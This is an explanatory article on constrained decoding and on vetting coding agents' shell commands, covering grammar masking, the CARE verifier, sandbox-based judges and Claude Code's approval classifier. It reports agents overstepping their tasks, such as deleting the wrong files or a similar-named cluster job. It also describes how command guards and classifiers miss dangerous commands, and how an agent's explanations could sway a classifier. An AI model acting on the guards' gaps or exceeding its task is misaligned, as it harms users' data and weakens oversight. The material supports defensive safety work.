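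A schema describes the JSON that a tool accepts, including which fields must be present, what kind of value each one takes and, for some fields, which values are possible. The software converts the schema into a grammar and masks every token that the grammar rules out. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* reports two drawbacks that Ted Sanders of OpenAI named when the company introduced the feature in 2024. The first request with a new schema is slow because of the conversion, and a confused model can keep printing valid output without end.

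Many users can constrain decoding only through the provider's schema feature. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that masking needs the scores of all tokens, while commercial services return only the tokens their software has picked. A customer therefore cannot attach PackMonitor to a closed model. OpenAI promises in its *Structured Outputs* documentation that answers will follow the customer's schema, including any list of permitted values. But dottxt, a company with a competing product, puts OpenAI's limit at 1,000 listed values. That is enough for one company's approved packages, but PyPI has about 700 times that many.

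Grammars can describe shell commands too. In the log-file example, a grammar for `find` would have ruled out the invented option `--older-than`. It would still have allowed the command that deletes the whole directory, because `find` accepts `-delete` in any position. A programmer could write a stricter grammar in which `-delete` has to come last, but it would also exclude some legitimate commands. No grammar could detect that `-mtime +300` should have been `-mtime +30`, since both are well formed and the right number depends on the request.

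### Type constraints

Many programming languages assign a type, such as number or text, to every value, and their compilers reject programs that mix types incorrectly. In tests by Mündler and colleagues, type errors caused 94% of the compilation failures in TypeScript programs written by models. Syntax errors caused only 6%, so a grammar alone would have prevented few of the failures.

The researchers built a checker that decides whether an unfinished program can still become one with correct types. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires text, but an earlier line defines `num` as a number, so closing the bracket here would be grammatical but cause a type error. The checker searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and allows the model to start writing it. The model then completes the call correctly.

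The software picks a token in the usual way and runs this checker only on that token, because checking every token in the vocabulary would take too long. If the token fails, the software sets its probability to zero and picks again. The smallest model's first pick passed 99.4% of the time.

Across six open models, the constraint cut the number of newly written programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on one set of problems and 56.0% on another. Perfect syntax checking would have cut that number by 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms, and the median running time increased by 39% and 52% on the two sets. Some failures remained because a model, after a forced correction, repeated itself until it ran out of time.

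*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same checker on the same six models and found that it made the programs worse. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the checker and 72.3% with it.

The checker does not cover all of TypeScript, so it rejects some correct programs. It rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that the smallest model had written and the real compiler had accepted. One of them called a function, `isPalindrome`, that it defined further down, which TypeScript allows but the checker does not. Under the constraint, the checker blocked the rest of the name after the model had written `is`, so the model continued with `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same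 forced choice sent the model into an endless loop.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Mündler and colleagues also knew that their checker was incomplete, so they kept every program that compiled without the constraint and applied it only when regenerating the ones that failed. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. Together, the results favour letting the model write freely, running the real compiler, and regenerating with the constraint only if compilation fails.

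To test whether the gaps in the checker were to blame, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for them to cover its whole grammar. With the complete grammar, masking improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they deliberately removed features from the grammar, results fell by as much as 97%. A rule that wrongly forbids a valid construction can therefore make results far worse than having no rule. This is a particular risk for shell commands and network configurations, where options differ between versions of the same program.

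### How masking distorts the choice among valid outputs

Even a complete and correct rule changes how often the model produces each permitted output. In the three-package example, suppose that the model gives `plumber` a probability of 0.90 after `pdf` and always ends the line after a complete name. Multiplying the model's probabilities along each path gives the probability that the model itself assigns to each package.

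| Package | Model's own probability | Share among the three | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tabula-py` | 0.12 | 50% | 67% |
| `pdfplumber` | 0.09 | 37.5% | 17% |
| `tabulate` | 0.03 | 12.5% | 17% |

The model considers `pdfplumber` three times as likely as `tabulate`, yet under masking the two appear equally often. The reason is that masking divides by $Z$ at every step, so a complete output $w$ ends up with the probability

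$$q(w) = \frac{p(w)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

An output gains most when the mask removes the most probability at the steps leading to it. On the path through `tabula`, the mask removed 70% of the probability at the second step, so both names on that path gained. If the permitted tokens already have nearly all the probability, every $Z$ is close to 1 and the distortion is small.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) first analysed the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model gave 0 and 1 about the same probability as the first digit, and the grammar permitted both. But after a 0, the grammar permitted only 00000, which the model would almost never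 have written on its own.

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by a second number, $c(v)$, before rescaling:

$$q^*(v) \propto p(v) \cdot c(v)$$

Here $c(v)$ is the chance that the model, continuing from $v$ without constraints, would finish with a permitted output. In the package example, $c$ is 0.30 for `tabula` and 0.90 for `pdf`. The first step then gives `tabula` a probability of 62.5% instead of 83%, and the final shares match the model's own. For real models and grammars, nobody can compute $c$ exactly because it depends on every possible continuation.

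ASAp, a program by Park and colleagues, estimates it by sampling. Each finished sample shows how much probability leads to dead ends, and the program uses this to correct the next sample. The estimates converge slowly on the exact values. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASAp can take 20 times as long as plain masking.

Their alternative, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. For each grammar, the researchers let the model write 1,000 texts without constraints and recorded the parser's state at every token and whether the finished text was valid. They then trained a small model on these records to predict $c$. On average, the result was four to five times closer to the exact distribution than plain masking, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. This measures how closely the output matches the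 model's own probabilities and does not show that more of the outputs were correct. If the model gives the wrong package a higher probability than the right one, an exact correction will preserve the mistake.

Other remedies train the model differently or add a drafting step. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for complete outputs, so it learns to avoid openings that lead to bad endings. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained version with the draft in its context. The draft makes the permitted tokens more likely, which brings $Z$ closer to 1.

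### Tool calls that are valid and wrong

Schemas guarantee that an agent's tool calls have the right form. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much they improve accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already wrote valid calls every time, and adding the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5, so about two thirds of the repaired calls seem to have become valid but not correct.

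A constraint can also suppress actions that the schema's author meant to allow. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes open-weight models that can call tools or follow a schema but stop calling tools when they must do both. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, explains how this happens. Some models start a tool call with a special tag that begins with an angle bracket. If the schema describes only the final answer, its grammar forbids that bracket everywhere, so the model cannot start a call.

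Lee's own experiment tests for the opposite error, calling a tool when none fits. Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each received 200 requests twice, once with the right tool among ten options and once without it. The prompt included an instruction to answer "None" if no tool applied. In the constrained condition, the mask permitted only the ten tool names and "None", so the models could always decline.

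For the smallest model in English, adding the mask to one-line answers raised the share of correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered the share of correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. Lee also compared the constrained answers with longer, completely free ones, across three models and two languages. The constrained answers had a clearly lower share of correct refusals in four of the six combinations, by as much as 29.5 points, and a clearly higher share in none. The damage grew with the amount of probability the mask removed, but only once that amount exceeded about half of the total.

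These models are very small, and larger ones may decline more reliably. But the result is relevant to any mask that leaves the model no way to stop. After `pip install`, PackMonitor permits only package names, so a model can no longer write on that line that the right package is uncertain.

### The dispute over formats and reasoning

Strict formats may also affect how well a model reasons before it answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML. It found that reasoning declined significantly under the format restrictions, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Distortion from masking was an obvious possible cause, and much of the later research tried to correct that distortion.

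In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to use a format without enforcing it, then repeated the same prompts with the mask on. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by about 1.6 more. Most of the loss therefore came from the instruction, and even perfectly correcting the distortion from masking could recover only a small part of it. The formatted answers were usually shorter than the free ones, and the models most often went from right to wrong where the length changed most.

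Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and sometimes did better. In one case, however, masking to enforce an XML grammar lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition mathematics by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of working out the problem. The older GPT-5 nano did well on the same prompts. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model for JSON and that the training did not carry over to XML.

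*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, June 2026) argued that the harm depends on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free text and only 52.5% in JSON. Haiku still scored 80.7% when a control prompt asked for the same details in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains little of the loss.

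Haiku 4.5 lost no points in *The Format Tax*. The difference from Fan's result is probably due to the formats. Fan's JSON schema required separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and Haiku often reached its token limit before giving the answer. This is a real drawback, but a higher limit could fix much of it. GPT-4o-mini's score still fell by 28 points when no answers were cut off.

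Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where JSON lowered its score from 96.2% to 91.0%. The difference is seven questions out of 133, which is weak evidence that JSON also harms leading models. Fan cites a causal analysis in which Yuan and colleagues found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and Fan's own results on easy problems agree. These results narrow the original claim that strict formats generally harm reasoning. The harm is clearest for weaker models, hard problems and elaborate schemas.

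The largest drop in accuracy in Fan's tests came from forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, a setting that many agents use. Accuracy fell from 60% to 10% because the model wrote only the function's arguments and none of its reasoning. When the function call was optional, the model mostly answered without it and scored 57%.

Both sides of the dispute recommend letting the model reason in free text and applying the format afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, although it requires a second call to the model. PackMonitor follows this order without a second call, because the model can explain its choice in prose before the mask takes effect at the package name.

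## Checking a shell command before it runs: the CARE verifier

A grammar for `find` accepts the command that deletes the whole log directory. Blocking that command requires checking what the finished command would do. The simplest static checks attempt this by comparing the command's text with a list.

### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users write three kinds of rule for shell commands. Deny rules block a command, ask rules make Claude Code request permission, and allow rules let the command run without asking. If several rules match, deny overrides ask, and ask overrides allow. The matching is literal. According to Anthropic's documentation, the pattern `ls *` covers the program `ls`, which lists files, while `ls*` without the space also covers `lsof`, a different program. The code editor VS Code has similar rules,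 and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls their matching "best effort".

Such rules work poorly because the same program can be harmless or destructive. `rm` deletes files, and with the options `-rf` it deletes whole folders without a confirmation prompt. The symbol `~` stands for the user's home directory.

| Command | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf build` | A folder of compiled files that the next build recreates |
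| `rm -rf ~/build` | A folder called `build` in the home directory |
| `rm -rf ~ /build` | The whole home directory, and a folder called `/build` |

The last two commands differ by one space. A rule that denies `rm -rf *` blocks all three commands, and a rule that allows it lets all three run. Users can write narrower patterns, but they would have to foresee every dangerous combination of options and targets. Anthropic's documentation calls patterns that try to constrain arguments "fragile".

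Claude Code has special handling for some programs with both harmless and harmful uses. It normally runs `find` without a prompt, because searching for files changes nothing, but it asks first if the command contains an action such as `-delete`. It would therefore stop and show the user both the faulty log-file command and the correct one, since both contain `-delete`, and the user would still have to notice the wrong order.

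Lists of forbidden commands also have gaps. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 such lists from public code repositories and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% failed to fully block the operations they targeted. Operating systems offer many ways to do the same thing, and a rule matches the form of a command rather than its effect. On average, a list needed 217 more commands to be complete. Chen and Lin assumed an attacker who chooses the commands, so their figures overstate the danger from honest mistakes. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* recommend deny patterns as protection against such accidents.

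The shell also makes checking harder by rewriting a command before running it. It replaces `~` with the path of the home directory and each variable with its value. If the variable in `rm -rf "$BUILD/"*` is empty, the command tries to delete everything on the disk instead of emptying the build folder. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) mentions a script for the game platform Steam that wiped people's hard drives because of a misunderstanding of this step.

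*Caruca* (2025) describes two older tools that inspect shell scripts more thoroughly than a list can. ShellCheck looks for common mistakes, including commands that would delete a system directory, and Shseer works out symbolically how each step of a script would change the file system. Both miss some errors. ShellCheck, for example, does not check that an option exists in the installed version of a program, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out. Both tools also report bugs to a programmer, whereas an agent needs a decision on whether each command may run.

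### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a program that makes this decision. CARE stands for Canonicalization, Attribution, and Resolution Engine. The program receives one command at a time, along with the locations of the agent's working folder and the home directory, and enough information about the file system to follow links. It does not receive the user's request or any earlier command.

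CARE first normalises the command. It removes outer layers, so that `sh -c "ls /var/log"` becomes `ls /var/log`, and undoes some kinds of quoting and encoding. It does this without running anything, and it keeps the original text so that later steps can examine both versions.

A parser then converts the command into a syntax tree, which separates program names, options, file paths and the operators that connect commands. CARE uses the tree to compute a structure score between 0 and 1. An ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another, scores 0.05, while a pipe into a program that executes whatever it receives scores 1.00. If a command has several scored features, CARE uses the highest score. If the parser fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE denies the command immediately.

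The meaning score depends on what the program does. CARE looks up the program in a lexicon of about 250 entries, each with a risk class and a base score.

| Class | Base score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `find` |
| Writing ordinary files | 0.15 | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` |
| Program not in the lexicon | 0.35 | |
| Network transfer | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync` |
| Running other code | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval` |
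| Changing privileges or permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Destroying data | 1.00 | `rm -rf /`, `mkfs` |

Risky options and targets add to the base score, up to a maximum of 1. For some programs, such as `docker` and `find`, extra rules separate dangerous uses from routine ones.

For the path score, CARE works out which files the command refers to and whether it would read or write them. Reading a configuration file under `/etc` scores 0.10, and writing to it scores 0.70. Reading or writing a private key scores at least 0.85, because reading a key is enough to leak it. Files in the working folder score 0. The whole command gets the score of its riskiest path.

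The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known dangerous idioms. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and 31 come from GTFOBins, a list of ordinary programs that people can misuse. The researchers wrote the other 16. Each rule has a confidence between 0 and 1, which CARE multiplies by a weight for the rule's origin: 1.00 for MITRE, 0.85 for GTFOBins and 0.60 for the researchers' own rules. The pattern score is the highest of these products.

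CARE adds up the four scores with fixed weights:

$$\text{score} = 0.3\, s_{\text{meaning}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{path}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{pattern}} + 0.1\, s_{\text{structure}}$$

The verifier allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. A score in between produces a warning, which CARE then has to resolve. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by trial on a separate set of commands, so the score is a rule of thumb, not a probability of harm.

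If a command has raised a warning, CARE denies it immediately when a rule from a public catalogue matched with a weighted confidence of at least 0.80, when the command belongs to a high-risk class and has a meaning score of at least 0.70, or when it writes to a protected path or accesses a secret. CARE sends the remaining commands with warnings to a judge, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The judge receives the command, the combined score and the names of the layers and rules that fired. It is instructed to answer SAFE or DANGEROUS, and to choose DANGEROUS when in doubt.

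### Two commands, step by step

The command `cat /etc/os-release` prints the name and version of the operating system. It has no risky structure, and `cat` only reads, so those two scores are 0. The file is under `/etc`, which gives a path score of 0.10. Assuming no pattern matches, the total is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, and CARE allows the command.

The command `rm -rf ~` deletes the user's home directory. CARE first expands `~` to a full path such as `/home/anna`. The paper's appendix lists `rm -rf /` as destructive, with a base score of 1.00, but gives no path score for home directories. This calculation assumes the same base score for a home directory and a path score of 0. If no pattern matches, the total is 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.30, which alone would only produce a warning. But the meaning score is above 0.70 and the class is high-risk, so CARE denies the command without asking the judge. If a MITRE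 rule also matched, with a confidence of, say, 0.90, the total would be 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57, and CARE would deny the command outright.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer uses `rsync` to copy a folder to another server. The command scores 0.40 for meaning and 0.75 for matching a rule about transfers between machines, for a total of 0.345, just under the threshold for denial. None of the conditions for automatic denial applies, so the judge decides, and it allows the command.

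| Command | Meaning | Path | Pattern | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cat /etc/os-release` | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | Allowed |
| `rsync` to another server | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.345 | Warning, then allowed by the judge |
| `rm -rf ~`, no rule matches | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Warning, then denied without the judge |
| `rm -rf ~`, a rule matches | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.57 | Denied |

By the published tables, both log-file commands score 0.03 and run, because CARE's lexicon lists `find` as a reading program and reading under `/var/log` has a path score of 0.10. An unpublished detail of the lexicon or one of the 139 rules may raise the score for `-delete`.

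### Results on 549 commands

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. Most of the dangerous ones came from collections of simulated attacks, and most of the safe ones from a public set of everyday shell commands. CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous commands and 3 of the safe ones, giving a false-negative rate of 24% and a false-positive rate of 0.91%.

The paper's main measure is F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, here 167 of 170. Recall is the share of dangerous commands that the check blocked, here 167 of 220. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

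$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.982 \times 0.759}{0.982 + 0.759} \approx 0.856$$

More exactly, CARE's F1 was 85.64%. The paper speaks of 12 baselines, but that number includes two versions of CARE and a run with no guard at all, which leaves nine competing guards. These are the most informative results:

| Guard | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | F1 | Average time |
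|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, the best rule-based competitor | 57.27% | 0.30% | 72.62% | 0.02 ms |
| Model judge that sees every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

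The judge contributed very little here. It received 23 of the 549 commands and changed the outcome for three, all harmless `rsync` transfers. That difference could easily be chance. The version without the judge, which blocks every command that gets a warning, did almost as well in about a seventh of the time.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Liu and colleagues wrote their own version of OpenClaw4Layer from its published description, and IBM did not design Granite Guardian to check shell commands. The model judge had 30 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading model. But it used the same underlying model as CARE's judge, so the test still shows that the fixed rules accomplished more than that model did alone.

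Meaning was the most useful of CARE's four scores. In the version with no judge, F1 fell to 58.31% without meaning, 68.04% without paths, 75.49% without patterns and 83.20% without structure.

CARE's performance also depends heavily on the lower threshold. Reducing it from 0.15 to 0.10 would have caught 96.82% of the dangerous commands, but would have raised false positives from 1.82% to 23.10%. This may be because some base scores fall between the two thresholds. A program missing from the lexicon scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 if nothing else about the command is suspicious, and a plain download scores 0.12. CARE lets both through at 0.15 but would stop them at 0.10.

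An F1 score from a test in which 40% of the commands are dangerous is a poor guide to everyday use, where nearly all commands are harmless. Liu and colleagues work through a case in which 1% are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop 76 dangerous ones and miss 24. It would also block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

The false-positive rate was much higher, between 8% and 13%, when the researchers used other collections of commands. Nearly a third of the harmless commands in that pool contained words such as `rm` that make a command look dangerous. At a rate of 10%, CARE would wrongly block about 990 of those 10,000 commands. But in a separate test with 300 ordinary tasks, it blocked only one command, and the share of tasks solved fell only from 57.33% to 57.00%.

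CARE's advantage over simpler rules is also small for commands that destroy data, the kind of mistake that matters most here. Only 26 of the 220 dangerous commands were of this kind. CARE caught 23 of them and OpenClaw4Layer caught 22. CARE's larger gains came from commands that involved credentials, changed permissions or set up programs to run later, which are more typical of attacks than of an agent's mistakes.

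### Generated attack commands

The researchers also tested the guards by running commands in sandboxes. They prompted Qwen3-Coder-30B for attacks and collected 600 of its commands, and each guard decided which to let through. Realised harm is the share of the 600 that passed the guard and ran successfully.

| Guard | Realised harm | Commands denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.83% | 0% |
| OpenClaw4Layer | 55.50% | 31.67% |
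| CARE | 52.50% | 38.67% |
| CARE without its judge | 37.33% | 54.00% |
| Granite Guardian | 26.33% | 71.83% |

CARE without its judge halved the harm, to 37.33%. Adding the judge raised it to 52.50%, because the judge approved about 90 commands that the fixed rules would have blocked. The judge was the same model that had written the commands, and Liu and colleagues suspect this made it more lenient. They recommend the version without the judge where preventing harm matters more than avoiding interruptions. The version without the judge caught 91.6% of a separate set of commands that people had deliberately disguised, while the model judge that saw every command caught 98.4%.

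The measure counts a command as harmful if it came from an attack prompt and ran without error, whether or not it damaged anything. It is therefore more useful for comparing guards than for estimating how much damage CARE would prevent on a real computer.

### An independent test

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used CARE to check a working agent's commands and compared it with their own system, Caper. They tested on SABER, a set of programming tasks in which an obvious way to carry out the request causes harm. Compared with no guard, CARE lowered the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 15.0%, but it also lowered the share that the agent completed safely from 57.4% to 47.9%.

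CARE barely reduced harm when the harmful code was inside a program that the command started. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. With CARE, the harm rate fell only from 71.6% to 69.6%. They paired each task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. CARE blocked the command in 2.0% of the tasks in each set.

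A typical command in these tasks was `./run.sh`, which doesn't show a checker what the script contains. Wu and colleagues also give the example of `make clean`, which programmers use to delete compiled files. A project file called the Makefile defines what `clean` does, so the command may delete the `build` folder in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

A stronger judge does not solve this problem if it is still given only the command. When Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the judge, harm fell to 44.1%, but the judge also blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins. It rejected every harmless script that the agent ran directly, apparently because the command did not show what the script did.

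### What the command alone cannot show

Whether a deletion is a mistake often depends on what the user asked for. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harm by coding agents, makes this distinction for temporary files. A user may have asked the agent to delete the ones it created, but deleting unrelated files in the same folder goes too far. The command may look much the same in both cases. Unlike the classifiers that some coding agents use, CARE does not receive the user's request, so it cannot distinguish the two.

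CARE can also miss a wrong target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes acting on the wrong object from acting more broadly than the task requires. CARE can catch some overly broad actions, such as deleting everything under a system directory. But if a user wants to delete `reports-old` and the agent writes `rm -r reports-new`, the command has the same program, options and kind of path as the correct one, so every score is the same.

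A command's safety can also depend on the commands before it. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory wrote commands that would have been correct in the intended one. A checker that has the current directory can work out each file's full path, but it cannot detect that the agent is in the wrong directory. Liu and colleagues leave out such cases, along with sequences of individually harmless commands that do damage in combination. They also do not list the values of ordinary variables among the information available to CARE, so CARE may not detect that `$BUILD` is empty.

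In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere (2026) argue more generally that nobody can reliably predict a shell command's effects, because they depend on the circumstances in which it runs. Their system instead tracks which files and servers a command uses and holds back its changes to files until they pass a policy check or the user approves them.

Caper also relies on observed effects. It runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed and shows a summary to a model judge, which either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On the tasks with hidden harm, harm fell from 44.1% when the judge saw only the command to 1.0% when it also saw the summary, and the judge blocked none of the harmless counterparts. These tasks suit the method because the dangerous tools always damage a protected file and the harmless ones never do. A summary of changes would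 not show whether the user wanted `reports-old` or `reports-new` deleted.

Wu and colleagues also had a model predict the scripts' effects from reading them. A judge that saw these predictions and the whole conversation let harm through in only 3.9% of tasks, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts. When the judge saw observed effects instead of predictions, it let harm through in 7.8% of tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless counterparts. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command. It also required cutting off the sandbox's network access, because restoring local files cannot retrieve data that a command has sent or undo a deletion on another server.

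## Who approves the command: people and a classifier in Claude Code

Coding agents have usually let the person who made a request decide whether to approve a command, because that person knows what the request was meant to cover, information that CARE lacks. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It shows the user the proposed action in a permission prompt and waits for a yes or no.

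A day's work can produce dozens or hundreds of these prompts, nearly all for harmless commands. This leads to approval fatigue, where people keep approving prompts without reading them. Many also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

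Even an attentive user may learn little from an approval prompt. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of those 105, the prompt showed a command such as `python3 setup.py` but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with its approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of a security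 or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The volunteers described their own habits, so the survey doesn't show how many dangerous commands they let through.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic measured that directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

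Anthropic also tested auto mode, the Claude Code feature in which an approval classifier takes the user's place, on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of cases in which only one side caught the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
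| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89.0%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them approve each command after the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

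The difference between 143 and 937 is far too large to be due to chance, but several features of the study favoured the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk, so people protecting their own files would probably do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the commands were obviously dangerous. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

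### Approvals in everyday use

On real projects, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that they are inattentive, because if one prompt in 1,000 concerned a harmful command, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's comparison with plans is better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back on some requests. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they think it is dangerous.

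Anthropic also compared the harm done in the two modes, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live production database. Harmful actions that were rated 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

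These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. A bias in the opposite direction could hide a larger difference. Users also chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The field data are consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on their own.

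### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, made it the default on most individual and team plans in August, and has since made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's deny, ask and allow rules still apply before the classifier. The exception is that auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one permitting every `python` command, because they would let the commands most able to do damage skip the classifier.

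Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project folder run without review, the edits on the reasoning that version control can show and reverse them. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier. One exception is a command that deletes a critical folder, such as `rm -rf ~`, which Claude Code recognises by a fixed rule.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. In the first, a model told to block when in doubt writes a single token, yes or no. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same material again and reasons in text before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few wait for the reasoning.

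The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or disabling logs, followed by a short list of exceptions. Under these instructions, anything the agent chose on its own also counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might have been someone else's.

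The classifier judges intent from the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that it created the files it wants to delete. It also removes tool output, because web pages and files can contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). When Anthropic's engineers restored both, the classifier did worse on their collection of harmful actions. When they removed the user's messages along with the explanations and tool output, it missed fewer harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

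The drawback is that the classifier lacks some information. If the agent cancels job abc123, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts. It now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, and information about whether the destination is public before an upload.

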